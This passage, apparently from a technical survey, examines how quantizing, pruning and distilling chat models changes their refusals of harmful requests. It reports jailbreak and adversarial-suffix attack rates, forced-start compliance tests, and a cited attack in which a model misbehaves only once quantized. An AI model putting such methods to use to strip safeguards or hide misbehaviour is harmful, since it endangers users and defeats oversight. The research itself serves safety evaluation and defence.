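The findings also differ on which models are at risk. Prasad and Pal saw clear damage in the model that started with the weakest safety. Kadadekar's worst case, Llama 3.2 1B, started among the strongest and refused every harmful prompt before quantization, by the judge model's count. Abbas and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 1B, on prompts from the same AdvBench set. Its refusal rate fell by 0.4 points in NF4, whereas Kadadekar's AWQ build lost 62 points by the phrase count and 37 by the judge model's, so the number of bits alone does not show which copy of this model would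 still refuse.

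## Why two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently

Rounding a model to 4 bits adds a small error to almost every weight, and AWQ, GPTQ and other formats produce different errors from the same original. Rounding sometimes changes how a model refuses requests, and there are two rival explanations. One is that refusal is easily disturbed, so any error as large as 4-bit rounding shifts a given model the same way. Audits would then disagree because they tested different models. The other is that the pattern of errors matters, in which case one 4-bit build could refuse less than the original while another build of the same model shows no change.

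If the behavior of a 4-bit model depends only on the size of the errors that quantization introduces into its weights, someone could test one 4-bit build and trust the others, but if it depends on the pattern of those errors, every build needs its own test.

Ege Kaya tried to separate the two explanations in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* The idea was to disturb a model's weights by as much as rounding does, but in other patterns, and see whether refusal changed in the same way.

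### Kaya's set-up

Kaya tested three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, on a single Apple computer with 16 GB of memory. The main 4-bit format was the default in mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple chips. This format rounds weights to the nearest value in groups of 64. Kaya decided on the main tests before collecting the data for them, but kept the plan in a private repository and not in a public registry.

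The experiment had two settings. In the "forced start", the model received one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and had to continue from there. This tests how readily a model that would otherwise refuse continues a harmful answer once it has begun. In the "free start", the model received a jailbreak prompt and began the reply itself, as it would in most real misuse. Kaya used 200 jailbreak prompts for exploration and reserved another 400 for the test.

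A judge model classified every reply by whether it complied with the prompt. For the forced start, Kaya also labelled 800 replies by hand without knowing which build had produced them.

### Flipped labels and changed rates

Kaya first measured how often the judge's labels change when the model hasn't changed in any important way. Running the same weights twice produced identical text every time. An 8-bit build predicts ordinary text almost exactly as well as its original, but it wrote a different reply to most of the forced-start prompts. The judge's label changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. The overall share of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

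Kaya attributes the flips to replies that are near the boundary between complying and refusing. A tiny numerical difference changes an early word, which then leads the rest of the reply toward either complying or refusing.

Suppose an original model gives harmful replies to 100 of 500 prompts, or 20%, and someone tests two builds of it:

| Build | Harmful replies that became safe | Safe replies that became harmful | Labels changed | Harmful replies in total |
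|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 25 | 25 | 50 (10%) | 100 (20%) |
| 4-bit | 20 | 50 | 70 (14%) | 130 (26%) |

The 8-bit build changed 50 labels with no change in average safety. The 4-bit build changed only a few more, but most changed in the same direction, so its rate rose by 6 percentage points. The usual statistical test for paired data therefore uses only the changed labels and measures whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would.

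Quantization often changes many individual answers but barely changes the total score, because the newly wrong and newly right answers nearly cancel out. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, quantized reward models, which score other models' answers during training. In one with about a billion weights, 4-bit rounding changed 119 of 2,985 decisions. Sixty became wrong and 59 became right, so accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested a Q4_K_M build of a 27-billion-weight model on 31,275 questions. It got 436 of them newly wrong, but its total score fell by only six. In their tests, changes unrelated to quantization, such as restarting the server or switching software, altered at most 0.92% of decisions, and every 4-bit effect was larger.

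The flips cancel only if the refusal rate has room to move both up and down. A model that refuses 98 of 100 harmful prompts can lose many refusals but gain only two, so even noise that favors neither direction would lower its refusal rate. Many original models in the audits refused nearly all the plain harmful requests, so a drop was easier to produce than a rise. In Kaya's two main comparisons, the original models gave the requested content 18% and 45% of the time, so either rate could have moved up or down.

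### One model got worse and another refused more

When the start of the response was forced, the original Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 18.0% of prompts, while its 4-bit version did so on 24.2%. Of the 101 labels that changed, 68 moved towards harm and 33 away from it. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 0.1% of the time.

The human labels show a much larger increase of 19.4 points, with a 95% interval of 6.0 to 33.4. The interval is wide because Kaya labelled every pair of replies that the judge rated differently but only a sample of the rest, so 25 pairs represent 393. Most of the disagreements between Kaya and the judge involved replies cut off at the 128-token limit. The judge tended to count a reply only if the harmful content had appeared, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it. Both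 sets of labels show an increase, as do those from a second judge model.

Llama-3.2-3B changed in the opposite direction and in the other setting. On the held-out jailbreak prompts, the original complied 45.0% of the time and the 4-bit build 34.8%. But the 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% against the original's 9.5%, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Kaya hadn't planned this last comparison, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

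Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either setting. During exploration, its 4-bit build complied with jailbreak prompts 10 percentage points more often than the original, which looked like a serious loss of safety. On the held-out prompts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Auditors who stopped at the first 200 prompts would have reported the larger difference as a finding.

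Kaya then tried other 4-bit formats on the two models that had shifted. The table gives the change in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points.

| 4-bit build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| mlx-lm default | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | build failed | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B, and MXFP4 did the reverse. Q4_K_M didn't shift either model significantly, which fits its good results in Kadadekar's audit. Q4_K_M uses slightly more bits per weight than mlx-lm's default, but that doesn't explain the difference, because an mlx-lm build of Qwen2.5-3B with the same 5.00 bits per weight still shifted by 4.1 points.

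General damage doesn't explain the pattern either. Kaya measured damage by how much less probability each build assigned to the original model's replies to harmless prompts. MXFP4 did the most damage in every model, but it didn't change Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behaviour. Instead, in about a tenth of its replies to harmless prompts, the MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B failed to stop and wrote an invented next message from the user. Llama-3.2-3B had the least damage of the three models at 4 bits but the largest shift.

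### Imitation rounding errors

Kaya tested whether other disturbances of the same size had the same effect by building altered versions of each model's real rounding error. The four weights from the earlier rounding example illustrate the method.

| Error added to the original | In the four-weight example | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | −0.02, 0, −0.03, −0.04 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
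| Mirrored | 0.02, 0, 0.03, 0.04 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three builds) | −0.03, −0.04, 0, −0.02 | −1.8 to +2.7 | −7.3 to −1.0 |
| Random (three builds) | 0.035, −0.012, −0.031, 0.024 | −2.5 to +2.0 | +0.3 to +6.5 |
| Half size | −0.01, 0, −0.015, −0.02 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | −0.04, 0, −0.06, −0.08 | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The real, mirrored, shuffled and random errors in the example are all the same size, measured by the square root of the sum of their squares, but they change a calculation's output differently. If the inputs to the four weights are 1, −1, 1 and 2, the real error lowers the output by 0.13, the mirrored error raises it by 0.13, the shuffled error lowers it by 0.03 and the random error raises it by 0.06.

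The random errors test whether any disturbance of that size would shift each model the same way as real rounding, and they did not reproduce those shifts. The shuffled errors keep the same values within each group of 64 weights but attach them to different weights, which tests whether the placement of the errors matters. Averaged across the shuffled and random builds, the shift was 0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B, neither distinguishable from zero.

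The mirrored error, which has the opposite sign to the real one, tests whether a model shifts in the same direction however it is disturbed. In both models, the direction of the shift reversed. Neither mirrored build differed significantly from the original, but each differed clearly from the real 4-bit build.

The effect grows steadily as the error is scaled up. The half-size build of Llama-3.2-3B is the most worrying for anyone who relies on quality checks, because its predictions of ordinary text were almost identical to the original's, yet it already complied 5.8 points less often.

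Kaya also checked that the software for running 4-bit files did not cause the shifts. Adding the real error to a full-precision copy reproduced both.

The controls are good evidence against a fixed lean in each model, but they don't show that the size of the error is irrelevant. Individual shuffled and random builds of Llama-3.2-3B moved its compliance by as much as 7 points in either direction, so an error of that size can evidently change refusal, and the direction depends on the particular error. The three shuffled builds also averaged about half the real shift, so the error values themselves may contribute, regardless of where they fall. And because Kaya ran the full set of controls only where a shift had already appeared, the real error was likely to look large beside random ones. The reversal and the steady growth with size are stronger evidence than the contrast between real and random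 errors.

These findings come from three small models that always chose the most probable next token, and they need repeating on larger ones. They do offer a simple explanation for why audits conflict. Each build has its own error, so two careful audits of the same model at the same bit width can reach different results. An attacker can also exploit rounding to make a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone quantizes it, as Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024.

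### Narrow margins

It is easier to predict which prompts will flip than which way the overall rate will move. A decision's margin is the gap between the model's scores for the option it picks and the alternative. If a model scores refusing at 5.0 and complying at 4.8, the margin is 0.2, and a small error can reverse the decision. With a margin of 3.0, the same error would leave the decision unchanged.

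Shewale and colleagues turn this into a formula by treating the effect of quantization as random noise added to the margin:

chance of a flip = Φ(−|m| ÷ σ)

Here m is the margin at full precision, σ is the typical size of the noise, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. If σ is 0.5, a decision with a margin of 0.25 flips about 31% of the time, while one with a margin of 1.5 flips about once in 700. In the reward models tested, 89% to 100% of flips occurred where the margin was less than twice the noise.

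The formula also helps explain why small models are affected more. In the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion weights, a quarter of all decisions fell within that vulnerable range, compared with 7% in the 8-billion-weight model of the same family.

The formula works less well for models that answer in text. Shewale and colleagues also tested ordinary chat models as judges, and in one case the formula predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. A chat model deciding whether to refuse is more like those judges than like a reward model, so the formula is at best a rough guide to how often refusal decisions will flip.

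Quantization may also change the margins systematically. A study of sixteen models by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) proposes that it shrinks them. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) tests a version of this idea in which the new margin is roughly c × m + b, where m is the original margin and c is usually below one. *HiFA4* (2026), which rounds part of a model's calculations to 4 bits, supports the idea that margins shrink. The gap between the top two answers narrowed even on questions that the original and quantized versions all got right, a change that accuracy scores would miss. But in Khan and Tiwari's model, a small one that picks from a list of options, the margins shifted by a constant amount and did not shrink.

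In this example, a margin is positive when the model favours refusing and negative when it favours complying. Shrinking a margin can't flip a decision by itself, but it makes the decision easier for noise to flip. A margin of 0.4 multiplied by 0.8 is 0.32, which is still a refusal. Noise flips decisions in both directions. A constant shift of −0.5 turns every refusal with a margin below 0.5 into compliance and flips nothing the other way, so it lowers the refusal rate. If refusal margins behave like this, rounding would have shifted many margins the same way in Kaya's two models, but Kaya did not measure margins directly.

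### The refusal direction

Ideally, a tester could look inside a quantized model to check whether its refusals had survived, without collecting thousands of replies. Research on how models refuse made this seem possible. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in these activations, meaning one particular combination of the numbers.

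Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for this direction in compressed models. They averaged the activations over a set of harmful prompts, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

refusal direction = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts

This gives one candidate vector for each layer and token position, and the researchers kept the one with the strongest effect on refusal. Adding this vector to a model's activations made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. Quantizing Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with AWQ or an 8-bit method did not change the layer or position of the best candidate.

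The refusal direction itself hardly moves either. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Kadadekar found a similarity above 0.97, an angle of less than 15 degrees, in every quantized build tested for it. Some of those builds had lost most of their refusals, so an intact refusal direction doesn't show that a build still refuses.

One possible reason is that a given prompt can produce less activation along the refusal direction even if the direction itself hasn't changed. Kaya measured this activation, which only partly tracked behaviour. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 4-bit build had less activation than the original, the mirrored build had slightly more, and the effect grew with the size of the error. But MXFP4 and one of the random builds lowered the activation nearly as much without making the model more compliant. With a free start, the 4-bit build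 lowered it even further, yet its behaviour did not change significantly. The measure tracked behaviour a little better in Llama-3.2-3B, except that the double-size error, which shifted behaviour most, moved the activation the opposite way from what this explanation predicts.

A model may also recognise danger and comply anyway. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, point out that the harmful reply then looks the same as one from a model that missed the danger. They look for danger-related words that the model's activations favour just before it starts to reply, and compare harmful prompts with harmless ones that merely sound alarming. This could show what quantization has damaged, but because a model can recognise danger without refusing, it can't replace a test of what the model does.

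### Rounding the key-value cache

The internal evidence is more useful for the key-value cache, the model's stored record of the conversation. Xu and colleagues studied why rounding this cache makes some models lose far more refusals than others. They took the harmful prompts each model refused before rounding and counted how many it answered afterward. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B lost 90% of its refusals. Gemma 2 9B lost under 1% at 3 bits and 92% at 2 bits.

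This count includes only refusals that turned into compliance, not the reverse, so ordinary instability could inflate it. Instability can't explain Qwen's collapse, because simple 8-bit rounding of the same cache flipped only 0.2% of the model's refusals. It could account for part of a smaller figure, such as Mistral 7B's 15.2%.

Xu and colleagues trace the losses to how values share a scale. The cache stores a list of numbers for each token, and each position in the list is called a channel. Suppose one channel ranges from 0 to 30 and another from 0 to 0.9. With 4 bits and a shared scale, the permitted values are 2 apart, so every value in the smaller channel rounds to zero. With its own scale, the smaller channel would have permitted values 0.06 apart and keep most of its information.

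They describe three ways in which refusal can fail:

- **Outlier-crushes-safety:** the information needed for refusal sits in small channels, and a few very large ones force the steps to be too wide. Giving channels separate scales restores most refusals.
- **Outlier-as-safety:** the information sits in the large channels themselves. Separate scales help little, so the most sensitive layers have to stay at 16 bits.
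- **Multi-layer dilution:** the information is spread over many layers, and small losses in each add up. Repairing one layer isn't enough.

Xu and colleagues test why refusals are lost by rounding the most sensitive layer twice, once with a shared scale and once with a scale per channel, and comparing the losses. If a model loses 40% of its refusals with a shared scale and 10% with separate scales, separate scales have removed 75% of the damage. A reduction above 70% suggests that small channels lost precision under the shared scale, while one below 30% suggests that the large channels carry refusal, which is called outlier-as-safety. None of the 11 models came in below 50%, so outlier-as-safety in its pure form remains theoretical. Qwen2.5-7B, at 54.5%, looks like a mixture of the two.

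The diagnosis matters because a repair that works on one model can be nearly useless on another. The table shows the share of original refusals lost with each repair.

| Model | Cache bits | No repair | First two layers kept at 16 bits | Separate scale for every 64 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 15.2% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 92.0% | 79.2% | 2.7% |

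The right repair usually takes little extra memory. Protecting Qwen's first two layers increases cache memory by 7%, and the separate scales increase it by about 3%. Phi-3.5-mini was an exception, since 15 of its layers had to stay at 16 bits, which increased cache memory by 47%. The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes of chip time per model and no retraining, and the step that compares scales needs as few as 20 prompts.

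In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, the version of this work at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou report recovering up to 97% of lost alignment. They attribute the differences between models to how developers trained them after pre-training, not to their architecture. If that is right, a provider that fine-tunes a model may need to diagnose it again. All of these tests kept the weights at 16 bits, so it is unclear how well the repairs hold up when a provider rounds both the weights and the cache.

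## Removing weights by pruning

Rounding changes almost every weight slightly, while a pruning method uses a score to choose which weights to remove. Pruned models have refused harmful requests much less or much more often than their originals, depending on which weights researchers removed.

### How a method chooses weights

The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda, a popular method from 2023, also considers the input that each weight multiplies. It runs sample data through the model and calculates

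score = |weight| × size of its input

The size of an input is the square root of the sum of its squared values across the sample data. *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) explains that Wanda compares only weights that feed the same output and removes the lowest-scoring share of each group.

Suppose three weights feed one output and one of them has to go.

| Weight | Typical input | Wanda score |
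|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| −0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Magnitude pruning removes −0.2, the weight smallest in magnitude, while Wanda removes 0.5, which has the lowest score. With these inputs, the original output is 0.55. Magnitude pruning raises it to 0.95, but Wanda lowers it only to 0.50.

The middle column depends entirely on the sample data. Suppose the first input stays near 0.1 in ordinary text but reaches 3.0 when a user asks for something harmful. The first weight then contributes 1.5 to the output, more than either of the other weights in the table. Wanda would still delete it if the sample data contained only ordinary text.

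### When zeros save money

*UniComp* measured the savings on Llama 3.1 8B. The two Wanda builds both have half of their weights set to zero.

| Build | Tokens per second | Delay | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41,498 | 955 ms | 20.4 GB |
| Wanda, zeros anywhere | 42,337 | 938 ms | 20.4 GB |
| Wanda, two zeros in every four weights | 71,194 | 588 ms | 20.4 GB |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 38,150 | 661 ms | 10.5 GB |
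| Minitron-Depth, half the layers removed, then distilled | 78,606 | 548 ms | 13.7 GB |

Setting scattered weights to zero made the model only 2% faster. Setting two in every four weights to zero, a regular pattern that lets the chip skip the zeros, made it 72% faster. Neither method saved memory. The test used 1,024-token prompts and 16-token answers, so it mostly measured prefill, and the gains may differ for long answers.

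The regular pattern also does more damage, because it removes two weights from every four even when three of them matter. The Llama build retained 84% of its performance on knowledge tests with scattered zeros, but only 61% with the regular pattern. Cost pressure still gives companies little reason to use scattered pruning, although safety researchers often test it.

### Refusals after pruning

Chhabra and Khalili pruned half of the weights in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B using Wanda. As sample data, they used either ordinary instructions with safety-related prompts filtered out or harmful requests paired with refusals. They tested each resulting model on 100 AdvBench prompts, with and without an adversarial suffix, which is text that an algorithm has optimised to defeat refusals. The table shows attack success rates.

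| Build | Llama 2, plain | Llama 2, suffix | Llama 3, plain | Llama 3, suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda, refusal data | 17% | 13% | 1% | 4% |
| Wanda, ordinary data | 17% | 24% | 4% | 13% |
| Magnitude | 60% | 35% | – | – |

Chhabra and Khalili counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so gibberish would count too. Magnitude pruning damaged Llama 3 so badly that they left out its results, and some of the answers behind Llama 2's 60% attack success rate may also be gibberish.

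The evidence for the effect of sample data is more convincing, because the two Wanda builds of each model have the same share of weights set to zero. Using refusals as sample data prevented most of the extra successful suffix attacks, and lowered average accuracy on five standard tests by less than 2 points. But the refusal data and the attack tests used different prompts from the same dataset, AdvBench, so the benefit may be smaller for other kinds of harmful request.

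Chhabra and Khalili argue that pruning harms safety more than quantization does because it changes the refusal direction more. The direction's cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.99 in their quantized models but between 0.34 and 0.90 in their pruned ones. However, in both models, refusal data moved the direction further than ordinary data did, yet preserved more safety. Most of the comparisons for pruned models also use directions from different layers or token positions, which could by itself lower the similarity. The one pruned build whose direction came from the same layer and token position as the original had a similarity of 0.90. Chhabra and Khalili also report no attack success rates for their quantized models, and Kadadekar's audit found builds that had lost most of their refusals even though the direction had barely changed.

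Their repair takes the original model's refusal direction and slightly strengthens one layer's output along it:

new weights = W + α r rᵀ W

Here W is a weight matrix in the pruned model, r is the original refusal direction, and α is 0.01 or 0.02. The repair reduced attack success rates by at most 41% in relative terms. For Llama 2 pruned with ordinary data, a reduction of that size would lower the success rate with suffixes from 24% to about 14%, still above the original model's 9%. In one of the tests on the magnitude-pruned model, attacks succeeded slightly more often after the repair. Benchmark accuracy changed by at most 2 points, but the repair makes some of the zeros in that layer nonzero, which slightly reduces the compression.

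Another approach is to prevent the damage. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that, when it detects an adversarial prompt, spares the parts of the model that matter for refusal. Its refusal rates were up to 50% higher than those of a comparable pruning method that used the same amount of computation.

### Pruning compared with quantization and distillation

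*UniComp* tested all three kinds of compression under one protocol. The table gives each compressed model's score as a percentage of the original model's. SparseGPT prunes weights and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. SmoothQuant rounds weights and intermediate results to 8 bits. Minitron and Low-Rank Clone derive a smaller model from the original and train it by distillation.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: knowledge | Reasoning | Safety | Qwen2.5 7B: knowledge | Reasoning | Safety |
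|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, scattered | 84 | 40 | 101 | 90 | 79 | 77 |
| Wanda, two in four | 61 | 31 | 96 | 83 | 51 | 89 |
| SparseGPT, scattered | 86 | 48 | 101 | 93 | 76 | 78 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 100 | 87 | 98 | 99 | 95 | 93 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 100 | 81 | 84 | 99 | 99 | 87 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 97 | 88 | 102 | 100 | 97 | 96 |
| Minitron-Depth | 92 | 47 | 86 | – | – | – |
| Minitron-Width | 95 | 61 | 84 | – | – | – |
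| Low-Rank Clone | – | – | – | 92 | 57 | 72 |

Quantization preserved ability best. Across all 17 builds, the rank correlation between retained ability and retained safety was −0.04, so ability scores did not predict which builds had stayed safe.

Each safety score averages three tests, so it can mask a large drop on one of them. The tests measure resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of plainly malicious requests, and avoidance of over-refusal. The Llama model pruned with Wanda in the two-in-four pattern kept 96% of its average safety score, but its score for refusing malicious requests fell from 87 to 60. Higher scores on the other two tests offset most of this drop.

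The methods differ more clearly in their scores for malicious requests. The quantized models stayed within about 3 points of their originals, while the pruned models lost 5 to 27 points and the distilled models lost 10 to 51.

The jailbreak scores are much less reliable. *UniComp* compared its judge model's labels with human labels, and they matched on 91 of 100 answers overall but only 8 of 13 in the jailbreak test. The judge marked a refusal as harmful because the model had replaced letters with digits, as the prompt asked, and marked some harmful answers that lacked punctuation as safe. *UniComp* argues that comparisons between builds are less affected because the same judge labelled them all. That holds only if the builds format their answers alike, which they may not, since compression often made them worse at following instructions.

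Some of the jailbreak scores also look wrong. Three different Qwen builds scored exactly 35.00, and both original models scored 86.97. Such matches are unlikely by chance in a test with 1,300 prompts. The three scores of 35.00 are the lowest safety figures in the Qwen column. The original Llama also scored 86.97 on malicious requests, so that test may have the same problem.

Sample data also affected pruning in *UniComp*, where the pruned Llama's score on school mathematics rose from 37% to 55% when SparseGPT used reasoning problems instead of general web text. The same change did not consistently help AWQ. Pruning may depend more on its sample data because deleting a weight removes its whole value, while rounding keeps most of it.

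### Removing whole blocks

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The share of unsafe prompts the models refused fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. But the pruned models also lost almost all their ability to do mathematics or call software tools, so anyone who tried them would have seen that they were broken.

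The greater danger comes from retraining, which repairs the obvious damage. Dhoka and colleagues retrained the pruned models on answers generated by the original models, using different mixtures of tasks. The original Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After retraining on a mixture that was chosen by a planning algorithm and included no safety examples, the pruned model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Retraining on an evenly divided mixture that included safety examples restored the original's excessive refusals.

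The study's combined safety score averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. The original model scores (97 + 49) ÷ 2 = 73, and the model retrained without safety examples scores (50 + 94) ÷ 2 = 72. The score fell by only one point, although the share of unsafe prompts refused fell from 97% to 50%. Dhoka and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases, a method that agreed with human labels on 92% of 240 answers. They did not check whether the answers not counted as refusals were harmful.

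### Pruning for safety

Hasan and colleagues reported in 2024 that pruning could improve safety. They pruned the attention layers of three models with Wanda and tested the models on 225 harmful tasks, each placed in ten jailbreak prompts. Llama 2 7B refused more often as they removed up to 20% of its attention weights, or about 6% of the whole model. At 30%, it refused less often than the unpruned model. Mistral 7B, which was the least safe of the three before pruning, did not improve.

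They suggest that light pruning helps the model focus on a harmful request rather than the story around it. Their measurements of attention fit this, but the other tests add little support. On AdvBench tasks placed in the same jailbreaks, refusals rose only from 5,699 to 5,706 out of 5,720.

Later researchers chose weights specifically for their part in harmful answers. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, collect a model's safe and unsafe answers to harmful prompts, calculate a Wanda score on each set, and divide:

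ratio = score on unsafe answers ÷ score on safe answers

If a weight of 0.5 has a typical input of 0.6 during unsafe answers and 0.2 during safe ones, its scores are 0.3 and 0.1 and the ratio is 3. The weight's size cancels out, so a high ratio means only that the weight's input is larger during unsafe answers. The method removes a tenth of the weights from one high-scoring component, recalculates, and repeats until about 3% of the model's weights are gone.

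In Mistral 7B, this cut unsafe answers from 22.8% to 1.2%, but over-refusal rose from 22.7% to 46.0% and a general quality score fell from 8.07 to 7.13. Removing 3% uniformly in a single pass left 11.2% of answers unsafe and lowered the quality score to 2.70. The safe answers were responses to harmful prompts, so many of them were probably refusals. The ratio would then preserve refusal more than helpfulness, which fits the rise in over-refusal.

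Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, removed far fewer weights. They estimated how much harder each harmful answer would be to produce without a given weight, then kept any weight that also mattered for ordinary instructions. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks. The models mostly kept their ordinary abilities, though they became more cautious and refused some harmless questions about finance. Training on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful behaviour. Orgad and colleagues present the work as insight into models, not as a defence ready for use.

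Their experiments also help explain how pruning can harm or improve safety. The weights that support refusing and those that support writing harmful answers are largely separate, and removing either set leaves the other ability mostly intact. Wanda with ordinary sample data does nothing specific to protect refusals, so it can delete weights they depend on. Si and colleagues remove weights that are active in harmful answers and spare those active in safe ones. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* cites a 2024 analysis by Wei and colleagues in which removing 3% of a model's weights compromised its safety. Si and colleagues made Mistral 7B much safer by removing about the same share.

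Refusals might be harder to remove by accident if they depended on more of the model. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually deleted the most safety-important neurons during fine-tuning, which trained the rest of the model to take over their role. This reduced the success of some attacks by up to 90%.

However, pruning for safety barely reduces the cost of inference. In Si and colleagues' speed test, the pruned Mistral 7B took 69.9 ms per request and the original took 70.4 ms, so a company looking only for savings would have no reason to use the pruned model.

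## Training small models to imitate large ones

A quantized or pruned model starts with the original model's refusals and may lose some of them. A distilled student is usually a different, smaller model, so it refuses a harmful request only if it has kept its own earlier ability to do so or learned to from its training examples. In *UniComp*'s tests, the largest losses in refusing plainly malicious requests occurred in distilled models. Using a safe teacher does not guarantee a safe student, because students have become less safe even when trained on a safer model's refusals.

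### What the student copies

A student can learn from the teacher's token probabilities, from its answers or from its reasoning traces.

Distillation on probabilities compares the two models at every token. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, use a common version of the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce:

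loss = (1 − α) × text loss + α × teacher loss

text loss = −ln(student's probability for the correct token)

teacher loss = sum of t × ln(t ÷ s) over all possible next tokens

Here t is the probability the teacher assigns to a token, and s is the probability the student assigns to it. The teacher loss is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. The setting α controls how much each part counts, and Budathoki and colleagues set it to 0.5, which weights them equally.

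Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Teacher (t) | Student (s) | t × ln(t ÷ s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.365 |
| Sydney | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.090 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.035 |

The last column adds up to a teacher loss of 0.24. The text loss is −ln(0.60), or 0.51, so the total is about 0.38. The text loss keeps falling until the student gives Canberra 100%, while the teacher loss is lowest when the student copies the teacher's 90%, 5% and 5%.

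Distillation on answers uses only the text loss and treats the teacher's answer as the correct text. It works even if the company that owns the teacher keeps the teacher's probabilities secret.

Distillation on reasoning traces applies the same loss to text that includes the trace. If the traces are short, the student also learns to reason briefly. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to make small reasoning models from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 samples of R1's output.

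### How a student gains skill without refusals

If all 800,000 samples were mathematics and programming problems, training would push the student towards R1's solutions, but the loss would not depend on how the student responds to someone who wants to build a bomb. A student that didn't refuse such requests before training would probably not refuse them afterwards, however well the teacher refused them.

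A student model that already refuses harmful requests can lose that ability, because training on new tasks also changes the weights that refusing depends on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Training data that contains few refusals does little to restore the ability.

Yamaguchi and colleagues note that DeepSeek gave R1 a round of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that used a safety model built from 106,000 labelled prompts. They found no documented safety training for the smaller models trained to imitate R1, which were only fine-tuned on its output. Two of those models started as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics.

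### Distillation on harmless tasks

Budathoki and colleagues tested whether harmless training data could erode a student's existing refusals. Their students were the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B. Each learned from a larger model in its own family (7 to 9 billion weights), using a standard set of everyday instructions and answers. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned each student on the same data without a teacher, using only the text loss.

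They also varied the prompt template. Chat models normally run with a chat template, which adds markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Some students trained on text with these markers and others on the same text without them, but the main tests always used the chat template. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, on two sets of harmful requests.

| Student | Test | Before | Fine-tuned, template | Distilled, template | Fine-tuned, no template | Distilled, no template |
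|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 12.2 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 28.7 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 35.2 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 |

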